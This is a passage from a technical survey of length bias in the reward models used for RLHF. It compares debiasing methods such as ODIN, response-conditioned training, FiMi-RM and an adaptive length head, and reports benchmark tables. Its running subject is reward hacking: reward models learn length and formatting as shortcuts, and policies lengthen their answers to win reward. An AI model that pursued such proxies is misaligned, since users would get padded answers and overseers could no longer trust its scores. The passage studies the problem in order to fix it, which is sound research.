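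|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 3,072 | 1,770 | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Best of 64 | 2,992 | 1,770 | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| DPO | 2,416 | 1,723 | 33.5% | 52.5% |

The raw win rates rose too, though by less (from 41.1% to 43.3% with DPO), so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the length correction. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, with a gain of 14 points on harder chat comparisons and a loss of 4 on reasoning. Unlike in the rewriting experiment, answers became shorter and overall judgment improved. Part of the gain could come from training on more than three times as many examples. A comparison with an equally large ordinary dataset would have tested this.

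These lengths don't show that the new reward model is indifferent to length. We would also need to know how long the answers were before selection, because a reward model that slightly favored short answers could produce the same averages.

The ties also mattered little. Without them, the DPO policy's answers averaged 1,722 characters instead of 1,723, and its length-controlled win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%. Most of the change evidently came from the pairs with one relevant response. None of the new pairs compare two relevant answers, so a reward model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. The results suggest that learning to ignore length carried over at least partly to relevant answers.

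The researchers also created an artifact by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of chosen responses before training. They then added the phrase at random to sampled answers and ran best-of-N. The robust reward model selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did.

The method assumes that only a response's fit to the prompt matters, and the researchers acknowledge that safety is an exception. The method labels a harmful rejected response as better than a response to a different prompt, and it can label a safe response and an unsafe one as tied. The researchers suggest filtering out such pairs with a separate safety model.

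### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

None of these designs teaches a reward model when length should count. Zhao and colleagues point out that users sometimes explicitly ask for longer and more detailed answers. A reward model that ignores length can't detect whether a policy has followed that instruction.

One way to teach a reward model to separate length from quality is to add a length limit to the prompt and relabel the two responses according to which one meets it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* did this with maximum lengths. When Cai and colleagues trained reward models on an extended version of this data, the models quickly learned to check the limit but became worse at judging quality. In some pairs, the better answer is labeled as the loser because it is too long, so the labels favor meeting the limit over better content.

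Response-conditioned training keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts. It makes two new pairs from each original preference pair. For the chosen response, it adds a length limit to the prompt that the response breaks, and trains the model to score the response higher without the limit. For the rejected response, it adds a limit that the response obeys, and trains the model to score the response higher with the limit.

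In the egg example, the limit might be "using 20 words or less". The chosen answer has forty words, so it should score higher on the plain question than on the question with the limit. The rejected answer has eight words, so it should score higher when the limit is there. Other pairs set a minimum length instead. With x₁ for the prompt whose limit the chosen response breaks and x₂ for the prompt whose limit the rejected response obeys, the added loss is

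loss = −log σ(r(x₁, chosen) subtracted from r(x, chosen)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected))

The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts. The reward model trains on these pairs together with the original ones. As Cai and colleagues note, the method needs no outside language model, because the only new text is the instruction about length. The reward model therefore can't learn to use a rewriter's style as a shortcut.

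Each new pair has the same response on both sides, so any fixed bonus for length cancels out. The loss on these pairs therefore doesn't penalize a reward model for favoring longer or shorter responses on ordinary prompts. Cai and colleagues hypothesize that a reward model learns length bias without treating length as a separate property, and that explicit instructions train it to distinguish length from quality.

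GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, once with the better response shorter and once with it longer, so that length would not help identify the better response. Always picking the longer response gets exactly half of these pairs right.

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
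| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

The response-conditioned models are well above the 50% expected by chance here, so they appear to be better at judging quality as well as less biased toward length. In a separate test, the researchers scored three versions of the same answer at increasing lengths. The ordinary model's scores rose with length, while the response-conditioned model's stayed nearly level. The method therefore seems to keep length from affecting scores much when the prompt doesn't mention it.

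GPT-4o's rewriting may still weaken the tests. The researchers used one instruction to rewrite the better responses and others to expand or compress the worse ones, which may have left traces that make the worse responses easier to spot. But the response-conditioned models never trained on such rewrites, so they could not have learned the traces from labels.

Both kinds of added pair are necessary. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 58.5% without the pairs built on chosen responses, and to 52.1% without those built on rejected ones. This makes sense because the prompt with a limit always loses in the first kind and always wins in the second, so a model trained on only one kind can learn to penalize or reward any limit. The drop also suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from having more training data.

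With PPO, the policies wrote answers 54% shorter than under the ordinary reward model, whether the reward model was built on Qwen2-1.5B or Qwen2.5-7B. ODIN shortened answers by 49% and 44%, respectively. When the researchers applied the method directly to DPO, the reduction depended on the starting model. Answers were 60% shorter for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 54% shorter for that of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 13% and 17% shorter for the instruction-tuned versions. In all four cases, the policy won 12 to 22 percentage points more of the quality comparisons than ordinary DPO did.

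## Reward models that come to favor shorter answers

Most of the methods described so far are meant to produce a reward model whose scores don't depend on length. Several strong recent models seem to favor shorter answers instead. In one test, they scored correct answers lower after a rewrite made them longer.

*One Bias After Another* describes this test, which uses GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then asked the same model to make the correct solutions at least two to three times longer without changing the answers, which raised the average length of those solutions to 477 words. A reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often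 at either length.

The researchers tested five reward models. OpenAssistant released the oldest in 2023 and built it on DeBERTa, an earlier type of language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced three of the others, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fifth, from the Allen Institute for AI.

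| Reward model | Correct solution preferred, concise | Correct solution preferred, verbose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, so it apparently couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and mostly favored the longer text. The four newer models could, but lengthening the correct solution made them less accurate. The Allen Institute model scored the incorrect solution above the concise correct one on 19% of problems and above the verbose correct one on 44%. All four newer models still scored the verbose correct solution above the incorrect one on most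 problems.

A reward model can reasonably score a padded solution lower. When Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers to simple questions, people preferred the verbose version only about a third of the time. The penalty is a mistake when it is so large that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct but padded one.

The test also has no verbose incorrect solutions. If the newer models penalize length, they should be especially accurate when the wrong solution is the long one. But lengthening the wrong solution would have the same effect if the models instead penalize something else about rewritten text. Comparing a longer and a shorter rewrite of each solution would separate these explanations. The rewriting model might also have added errors to the steps while keeping the final answer, and the researchers don't describe a check for this.

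### Removing the length direction

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, its internal activations, and computes the score from them. The researchers averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that points from concise to verbose. For any new response with activations h, they remove the part that lies along p:

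new h = h − (p · h) p

If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, the effect on the reward is

new reward = old reward − (w · p)(p · h)

The product w · p measures how much the reward model was adding or subtracting for verbosity. The correction lowers the scores of verbose responses when the product is positive and raises them when it is negative, so the same procedure can correct a bias in either direction.

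After the correction, the Allen Institute model preferred the verbose correct solution on 75.5% of problems, up from 56.2%, and Skywork's Qwen 8B model did so on 81.4%, up from 71.0%. Their accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed. The DeBERTa model fell to 46.6% on verbose solutions, about the same as on concise ones, which suggests that its scores had depended on little besides verbosity. Skywork's Llama model gained only 2.1 points, too little to rule out chance.

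These results show that the reward models were responding to something the rewrites had in common. That could be length or a repetitive style, because the researchers built p from rewrites by the same model with the same instruction. The correction also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, by an average of 0.8 points across all five models and from 79.8% to 77.9% for the Allen Institute model.

### The same models on other tests

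On other tests, the newer models often favor longer or more elaborate answers. Liu and colleagues tested their models on RM-Bench, where higher accuracy on Easy comparisons than on Hard ones suggests a preference for elaborate answers. The table compares this accuracy gap with the result on mathematics and with two within-prompt correlations from *One Bias After Another*, each based on 64 sampled answers per prompt.

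| Reward model | Verbose minus concise, GSM8K solutions | Easy minus Hard, RM-Bench | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +34.2 | – | +0.17 | +0.30 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −25.0 | – | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | −13.9 | +21.8 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | +35.5 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
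| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | −7.5 | +10.5 | +0.13 | +0.02 |

All three Skywork models did better on RM-Bench when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. Formatting explains some of this, since the elaborate versions can include headings and lists. But the three models' scores also had small positive correlations with length on ordinary answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. Only the Allen Institute model had a negative correlation on those answers.

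Even on mathematics, the penalty nearly disappeared when the answers were ordinary samples instead of deliberately lengthened ones. Removing a length direction also barely changed which samples the newer models picked. In best-of-64 on GSM8K, their accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, while the DeBERTa model's rose from 32.8% to 36.4%.

These reward models penalized solutions that a rewrite had stretched to nearly 500 words, but elsewhere length had little effect on the reward or raised it slightly. Calling the models biased toward short answers in general would therefore be misleading, and a single number for length bias can't describe both results. The reward may rise with length up to a point and then fall, or the effect of length may differ between mathematics and other subjects.

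### Length and reward are not related by a straight line

Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to an ordinary reward model and found that reward rose with length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and sometimes dipped. Many corrections nevertheless subtract a fixed amount per token. Suppose the reward rises by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and is level after that, and answer lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 300 tokens. Subtracting 0.0026 per token brings the correlation between length and reward to zero. But going from 0 to 100 tokens still adds 0.74 to the score, while going from 100 to 300 now subtracts 0.52. The corrected model therefore favors longer answers up to 100 tokens and shorter answers beyond that, even though the overall correlation is zero.

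Lamparth and colleagues tested a fixed penalty per token during GRPO, using Skywork's Llama 8B reward model. The penalty shortened the policy's answers. It also made the policy more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but not on a multiple-choice test. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the curve before correcting for it:

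1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up whatever length bias the data produce.
2. They train a small network to predict the reward from the response's length alone. It has about 6,400 parameters, compared with billions in the reward model.
3. They continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with an added loss for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. They switch between updating the reward model and updating the network every eight steps.

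The small network is trained to maximize the correlation between its predictions and the reward. Since its only input is length, its optimal prediction is the average reward at each length, up to a change of scale. If longer answers in the data really are better on average, this curve includes their higher quality as well as the bias, and the third step removes both.

In best-of-8 with Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced the average length of the chosen answers from 638 to 543 characters and raised their length-controlled win rate against the SFT model from 68.3% to 72.6%. With GRPO, length fell from 1,285 to 999 characters and the win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4%.

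The curve contributed little to these gains. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line and kept everything else the same, the best-of-8 win rate fell by less than a point, to 71.7%, and answers averaged 501 characters. Polynomial regression, which can also fit a curve, gave only 67.1%. Most responses in their training data were under 300 tokens, so a straight line may do worse where lengths vary more.

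FiMi-RM didn't reverse the bias. With Gemma2-9B, as with Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected reward model was still more accurate when the longer response was the preferred one, though only by 3 points.

### When a longer answer is better

Even a curve that is right on average would be wrong for some prompts, because people want more detail on some questions than on others. Suppose prompts are split evenly between requests for explanations and school mathematics problems, and an extra paragraph makes explanations 1 point better and mathematics solutions 1 point worse. A reward model that ignores length would match the average effect of zero but misjudge the extra paragraph on every prompt.

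Bu and colleagues designed a reward model that can treat length differently on each prompt. It has three outputs, all computed from the same underlying language model. The quality head q scores the response apart from its length, and the length head ℓ tracks how long it is. A third output, a(x), reads only the prompt and sets how much length should count:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + a(x) · ℓ(x, y)

Bu and colleagues add two losses to keep the first two heads separate. One pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward 0 and the length head's toward 1. The other discourages the two heads from using the same internal features. Training with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the combined reward then raises a(x) for prompts where longer answers tend to win. Unlike a fixed length bonus, a(x) can be large for one prompt and small or negative for another.

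On WebGPT, the adaptive reward model was right on 63.2% of pairs, one point more than the standard model, and its scores had a correlation of only −0.02 with length. It was right on 69.5% of the pairs that the longer response won and 53.5% of those that the shorter one won. The average of these two figures is 61.5%, compared with 58.2% for the standard model, so the gain doesn't come from a test set that favors long answers.

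The same figures show that a correlation near zero doesn't mean the model ignores length. If it was right on 53.5% of the pairs where the shorter response was preferred, it chose the longer response in the other 46.5%. Across both groups, it chose the longer response close to 60% of the time.

That may be appropriate for WebGPT's questions, but the method can't establish this because it learns a(x) from the same labels as everything else. If raters were more easily impressed by long answers to explanatory questions, a(x) would reproduce that bias.

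Bu and colleagues checked a(x) against ratings from four Reddit forums. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the others, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The adaptive model depended more on length in forums where people's ratings also depended more on it, while the standard model depended heavily on length in all four. This is weak evidence that the adaptive model learned when length matters, because it covers only four forums.

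The results after PPO were more encouraging. The policy trained with the adaptive reward model wrote answers averaging 228 tokens, longer than the SFT model's but shorter than the standard policy's. GPT-4o preferred its answers in 37% of comparisons with the standard policy, and the standard policy's in 28%. The adaptive policy also won on both groups of prompts, which neither the balanced policy nor ODIN did. No one appears to have tried the method on reward models that penalize verbose mathematics.

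### Training data, base model or date

*One Bias After Another* attributes the newer models' penalty on longer answers to their training data, which it says was selected to eliminate a preference for verbose responses. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers didn't train reward models both with and without the curation, and neither paper they cite for the curation describes its data selection as a correction for length.

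Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, using search engines to verify facts and running code. Language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. The researchers trained a reward model on the labeled pairs, found where it made errors, and focused the next round on similar pairs. In the second stage, they kept pairs whose existing labels agreed with trained reward models and had language models recheck others.

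No step in this pipeline balances pairs by length, but the pipeline could still have changed the length bias indirectly. Annotators who check facts are less likely to choose an answer only because it looks thorough. The second stage could also have strengthened any bias against longer answers in the reward models used as filters, because pairs whose labels matched their rankings were more likely to stay in the data.

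Liu and colleagues tested how parts of the curation affected only average benchmark scores. In an early round, labels from annotators who saw just the conversation and the two responses raised the average by 0.4 points. Labels from annotators with detailed guidelines and outside tools raised it by 3.2 points.

The Allen Institute data are even less likely to have been deliberately corrected for length. Malik and colleagues combined 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o with 80,000 from an earlier Skywork collection, and they describe no balancing for length. Language-model judges often favor longer answers, so the GPT-4o pairs may well have favored them too. Yet the Allen Institute model had the largest penalty on verbose solutions. The Skywork pairs don't obviously explain this penalty either, since the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had also trained on Skywork data and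 tended to prefer verbose answers.

Comparing the five models can't establish the cause. Only the DeBERTa model favored verbose solutions, and it differs from the others in base model, training data, date and mathematical ability. The Allen Institute model and Skywork's Llama model are easier to compare because both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their penalties of 25.0 and 7.5 points suggest that training choices affect the size of the bias. Differences among the three Skywork models, which share training data, show that the base model can also affect it.

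The best evidence that training can change the direction of a length preference is the experiment by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, where reweighting the same pairs by length difference was enough to reverse a preference for elaborate answers.

The fact that some reward models come to favor shorter answers counts against the idea that they have a fixed bias toward length that training can't overcome. They could still have a weaker bias that appears when the data allow it. Bu and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, length bias did not appear in every combination of model and dataset they tried. They suggest that it depends on the data, training method and architecture together.

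Malik and colleagues have already trained 120 reward models with different base models, datasets and training settings. Running the concise and verbose solutions through those models would show which of these choices changes the direction of the bias.

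## Why a reward model can come to rely on length

In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer response won between 56% and 63% of the time, but the reward models' scores had within-prompt correlations with length of 0.55 to 0.72. These correlations measure how closely the scores follow length, not how much the score rises with each extra token, so they don't show that training turned a small skew in the labels into a strong preference.

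Suppose a reward model has learned only to add 0.0024 to the score for each token. If one answer is 100 tokens longer than the other, it scores 0.24 higher and has a 56% chance of being preferred, about the same as in WebGPT's labels. Because only length affects the score, the correlation between length and score is exactly 1.

If the reward model also learns to recognize quality, the correlation falls while the reward for length stays the same. Let w be the reward per token, s the standard deviation of length among answers to one prompt, and q the standard deviation that quality adds to the scores. If quality is unrelated to length,

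correlation = w·s / √((w·s)² + q²)

With s = 50 tokens, this gives:

| Reward per token (w) | Spread from quality (q) | Correlation with length | Chance that 100 extra tokens beat an equally good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 | 0 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 0.0024 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 56% |
| 0.0024 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.0100 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 73% |

The second row has nearly the same correlation as the WebGPT reward model (0.72), without amplifying a 56% skew. The last two rows have the same correlation, although an extra token adds about four times as much reward in the last one.

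Researchers can detect amplification from the slope, w, or from the predicted probabilities. For the second method, they average the probability that the reward model gives to the longer response in held-out pairs and compare it with how often that response won. Counting how often the longer response scores higher can't replace this comparison, because a model that gives every longer response a 56% chance of winning ranks it first in 100% of pairs.

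*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained an ordinary reward model as a baseline. Its accuracies on pairs the longer response had won and pairs it had lost imply that the model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of test pairs, though the longer response had won only 66%. The model may have amplified the preference for length in its training data, or the gap may come from turning moderate probabilities into yes-or-no choices.

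On WebGPT, answers were 130 tokens longer after PPO, and their average reward was 0.70 higher. If length accounts for all of that increase, the rough slope is 0.0054 per token, and 100 extra tokens would give an answer a 63% chance of being preferred. This slope would match the 55.7% skew in the labels if the two responses in a typical pair differed by about 43 tokens. If they differed by more, training exaggerated the skew. Singhal and colleagues don't report the typical difference, so their figures can't show whether it did.

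The correlation of 0.72 shows that the WebGPT reward model learned little that was unrelated to length. Squaring it gives 0.52, so roughly half of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt was associated with length. Some of this may reflect content that longer answers tend to include. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that scored answers against written checklists, without a reward model trained on preferences. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required including something, which carried 90.2% of the weight, but had no such advantage on items that required leaving something out.

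### What reward models learned from each pair

To find out why their reward models learned so little besides length, Singhal and colleagues examined how the models fit each training pair. They trained the models for five epochs and measured confidence as in confidence-based truncation, by how much higher the chosen response scored than the rejected one on average. Confidence is negative if the model ranks the pair wrongly.

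Most pairs had a confidence near zero that changed little between epochs. When Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by confidence, groups with higher confidence also had higher length-heuristic accuracy, most clearly on WebGPT. The models' confident predictions, right or wrong, therefore mostly favored the longer response. The researchers suggest that reward models have trouble learning from most pairs and may rely too much on a small set of easy ones that fit the length rule.

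A weak length rule would produce the same pattern by itself. At 0.0024 per token, the confidence is 0.72 when the preferred response is 300 tokens longer and −0.72 when it is 300 tokens shorter. A 10-token difference gives only about 0.02 in either direction. We would therefore expect this pattern from any reward model that relies mostly on length, so it doesn't show that the easy pairs caused the reliance.

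Removing pairs and retraining is a better test of the cause. On RLCD, the researchers first removed the pairs with confidence near zero. The remaining pairs kept the same overall pattern of confidence, which the researchers interpret as an intrinsic tendency of these pairs to lead the model to learn length. When they removed the easy pairs instead, confidence on the rest clustered more tightly around zero and varied less between epochs, much as it had on WebGPT. The easy pairs had apparently supplied much of what the reward model could learn, and removing them did not help it learn subtler patterns from the others.

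Adding pairs had a more encouraging effect. With random pairing on WebGPT, the reward model learned the added pairs with high confidence. Its confidence on the original pairs stayed mostly the same, but was now clearly positive for more of them. Learning to check whether an answer fits the prompt may have helped the model with some of the original labels.

### Labels can reverse the preference

The harmlessness reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data is evidence against a built-in preference for long answers. The labels were hard to learn, and the model reached only 68% accuracy on held-out pairs. If reward models favored longer answers whenever other features were hard to learn, this one should have too. Instead, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. The policy's outputs eventually started to look strange,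 so the reward model seems to have relied on other shallow features.

The newer reward models that penalized lengthened mathematics solutions in *One Bias After Another* are also evidence against a fixed preference for length. A reward model may still quickly learn to use length in whichever direction the labels favor. This would be shortcut learning, which *DynaCF* (2026) defines as relying on correlations that predict the training labels but don't fit the intended task.

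Noisy labels, a model that is too small, a tendency to learn simple patterns, and features inherited from pretraining could each lead a reward model to use length as a shortcut. These possible causes need different remedies. Cleaner labels would help with noise, for instance, but might do little about an inherited feature.

### Noisy labels and rare features

Random labeling errors can't create a preference for length. Suppose raters choose the longer response 60% of the time, and then 20% of all labels flip at random. The longer response wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. The errors reduce the skew, and they wouldn't introduce one into a balanced dataset.

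But noise also weakens the evidence for every other feature, and the loss matters less for length because nearly every pair differs in length. WebGPT has about 18,000 training pairs. If raters ignored length, chance would typically move the longer response's win rate about 0.4 percentage points from 50%. The actual rate is 55.7%, about 15 times as far from 50%.

Now suppose that one response contains a factual error in 1% of the pairs, and that raters reject the response with the error 60% of the time. Only 180 pairs are then relevant, and chance would typically move the rate by 3.7 points. The observed rate is 10 points from 50%, less than three times that amount. Raters in this example care more about errors than about length, but the labels contain much stronger evidence about length.

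A reward model trained on these labels would depend heavily on length even if it had no special tendency to learn simple features. With more data, it could also learn to penalize errors. This would lower the correlation between its rewards and length, but might not change the reward for each additional token.

### Model size

A larger reward model might detect errors and good explanations that a smaller one misses. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing LLaMA-7B with LLaMA-2 13B. Accuracy improved only slightly, in one case from 80% to 81.2%, and they concluded that size was not the main obstacle. However, the larger models had less than twice as many parameters, and they did not report whether those models' scores were less correlated with length.

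*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* includes results for a wider range of sizes. The first two accuracy columns below come from RewardBench and the last two from RM-Bench, where the elaborate answer is correct in Easy comparisons and wrong in Hard ones.

| Reward model | Parameters | Longer response correct | Shorter response correct | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
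| GRM | 2 billion | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 8 billion | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 52.4% |

On RewardBench, only the 8-billion-parameter model was much less accurate when the shorter response was correct. On RM-Bench, all three models scored about 40 points lower on Hard than on Easy. The models differ in their training data and base models, so we can't isolate the effect of size from this table. But one of the models is 35 times larger than another and favors an elaborate style about as strongly.

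### Whether length is easy to learn

A reader can tell which of two responses is longer without understanding either. If the same is true of a language model, a weak learner should pick up length while missing subtler features. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) based a training method on this idea in *Loose lips sink ships*.

The study trained two reward models together on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The main model used a 7-billion-parameter language model. The other, called the bias-only expert, had 560 million parameters, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input to obscure the meaning of the text. The method multiplies the two models' outputs, which amounts to adding their logarithms, and trains on the combined result. Afterward the developer discards the bias-only expert and uses the main model for PPO.

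The training loss doesn't determine which model learns the length rule. If fitting the labels requires a bonus of 0.4 for the longer answer, either the main model or the bias-only expert could supply all of it, and the combined score would be the same. The method works only if the bias-only expert learns the rule faster, so that the main model can do little to reduce the loss further by learning it too.

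Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 responses from an SFT model and found that an ordinary reward model's scores rose with length, while their main model's scores were more even across lengths. The bias-only expert, a small model reading noisy text, had apparently learned something close to length, although they never gave it length as a separate input. It may also have learned other coarse features, such as tone, because nothing in the training restricted it to length.

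Evidence from inside reward models also suggests that information about length is readily available to them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* found neurons whose activity followed response length in GRM and FsfairX, mostly in the early layers. But this activity doesn't necessarily affect the score. The researchers replaced the activity of about 1,900 FsfairX neurons, selected for length and four other style features, with constant values. The model then chose the longer response in 63.4% of new preference pairs, compared with 63.2% before. In GRM, where they replaced the activity of about 21,500 neurons, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

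Random labels would test the learner more directly. If a coin toss decided which response was labeled as chosen, length would predict nothing on average. A consistent preference for longer responses across runs would then have to come from the learner or its base model. If some runs favored long responses and others short ones, the learner would readily use length but have no consistent bias toward longer answers.

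### Separating length inside the reward model

*ODIN* tests whether a reward model can do without length when it learns from the same skewed labels. Of its two outputs, or heads, the quality head gives a score q and the length head, which the developer later discards, gives a score ℓ. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum. An added loss controls how each head relates to length:

length loss = |correlation of q with length| − correlation of ℓ with length

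A second loss keeps the two heads from using the same internal features, as in the adaptive reward model that Bu and colleagues later built. Both losses would be small if the quality head's weights were all zero, so the method also fixes the size of each head's weights.

The researchers trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, with Vicuna-7B as the base model.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer response won | Accuracy, shorter response won |
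|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| *ODIN*, quality head | 0.01 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length nearly vanished, while accuracy fell by less than one point. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore fit these labels almost as well without the overall correlation. Nothing in ordinary training favors that solution, since length helps predict labels when the longer response wins 66% of the time.

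The split accuracies imply a much smaller change, with the quality head still scoring the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, down from 78%. One reason may be that the length loss uses a correlation across a batch of responses to different prompts. As the example with eggs and the First World War showed, such a correlation can be zero even if the longest answer to every prompt scores highest. The longer answer may also have been better in many of the pairs, which would justify some of those higher scores.

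### How little data a shortcut needs

A controlled experiment with formatting shows how quickly a reward model can learn a shortcut. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. They then added a few pairs in which both responses had the same text, but only the chosen one used bold text or a list. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 further pairs for each format, which also differed only in formatting.

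| Share of added pairs | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points.

The 88% figure shows that the reward model usually scored bold text higher. But even a tiny bonus for formatting can decide between otherwise identical responses, so these percentages don't measure how large the bonus is. Bold text might still matter little when one answer is clearly better.

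The added pairs were also the only ones in the data that contained the format, so no other pair contradicted them. The two responses in each added pair differed only in format. Length differs in almost every ordinary pair, and many of those pairs favor the shorter response, so a hundred constructed pairs would probably have much less effect on a preference for length.

The bold version won 57.5% of comparisons even when the training data contained no bold text, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering doesn't fully remove the bias. With 200 test pairs, however, the margin of error is about 7 points. In a later experiment in the same paper, similar filtering reduced how often the reward model preferred the bold version from 89.0% to 49.0%, and the list version from 92.5% to 52.5%. Most of the preference for formatting therefore came from the training data rather than the learner.

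Filtering discarded 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate on RewardBench. The researchers also adapted *ODIN*'s two heads to formatting and trained on the unfiltered data, which brought the preferences down to 50.5% and 53.0% with little or no loss of accuracy. These test pairs compare responses to the same prompt, so the objection about pooled correlations doesn't apply to this result.

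### What the base model contributes

Developers build reward models from pretrained language models, so two reward models can start with different features and learn different things from the same labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference pairs with identical settings.

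The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words before any preference training.

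The gap between the two reward models was widest early in training, then narrowed and stabilized about a third of the way through. Larger datasets reduced it further, and Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming most of it takes roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Even that many pairs did not close the gap between a model built on Qwen and the other two.

This experiment shows that differences between base models can persist after training on identical labels. It tested values in one-word answers, however, so it can't show that reward models inherit a preference for length. If they do, and that preference persists in the same way, WebGPT's 18,000 training pairs would be too few to erase it. That could explain why Llama-3-8B kept a small positive correlation with length after training on balanced WebGPT data, while two Vicuna models did not.

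An existing bias might also be hard to remove if training can change only part of the model. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* compared two ways of retraining a biased reward model on the same rewritten pairs. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, raised accuracy to about chance on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, left accuracy on those pairs at about 25%.

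The bias may depend on weights whose effect LoRA couldn't offset, but two choices in the setup may also have limited LoRA. The researchers froze the final layer, which computes the score, during the LoRA run. They also used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. After LoRA training, accuracy in each of RewardBench's four categories was within 1.5 points of the original model's. The training seems to have changed the reward model very little overall, so its failure to remove the length bias doesn't show that the bias was especially hard to remove.

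## How optimization turns a small length preference into longer answers

Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 to the score for each token. If two equally good answers differ by 20 tokens, the longer one scores only 0.1 higher, which gives it a 52.5% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. Yet the best policy for this reward could produce answers that are 180 tokens longer on average.

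### How far the average length can move

Assume that the SFT model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths with a standard deviation of s tokens, and that the reward rises by w per token. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the SFT model's probability of each answer by exp(reward / β). With w = 0.005 and β = 0.1, each extra token therefore makes an answer about 5% more likely than before. Multiplying a normal curve by an exponential moves its center but doesn't change its width:

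increase in average length = w · s² / β = 0.005 × 60² / 0.1 = 180 tokens

The quantity w · s² is the covariance of reward and length. Lamparth and colleagues generalize this result to any number of normally distributed features, where each feature's average moves by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Length can therefore grow even if the reward model gives it no weight. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with more lists, and the SFT model's longer answers contain more lists, reward and length have a positive covariance and the policy's answers get longer.

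For best-of-N, the increase depends on the within-prompt correlation instead of the covariance:

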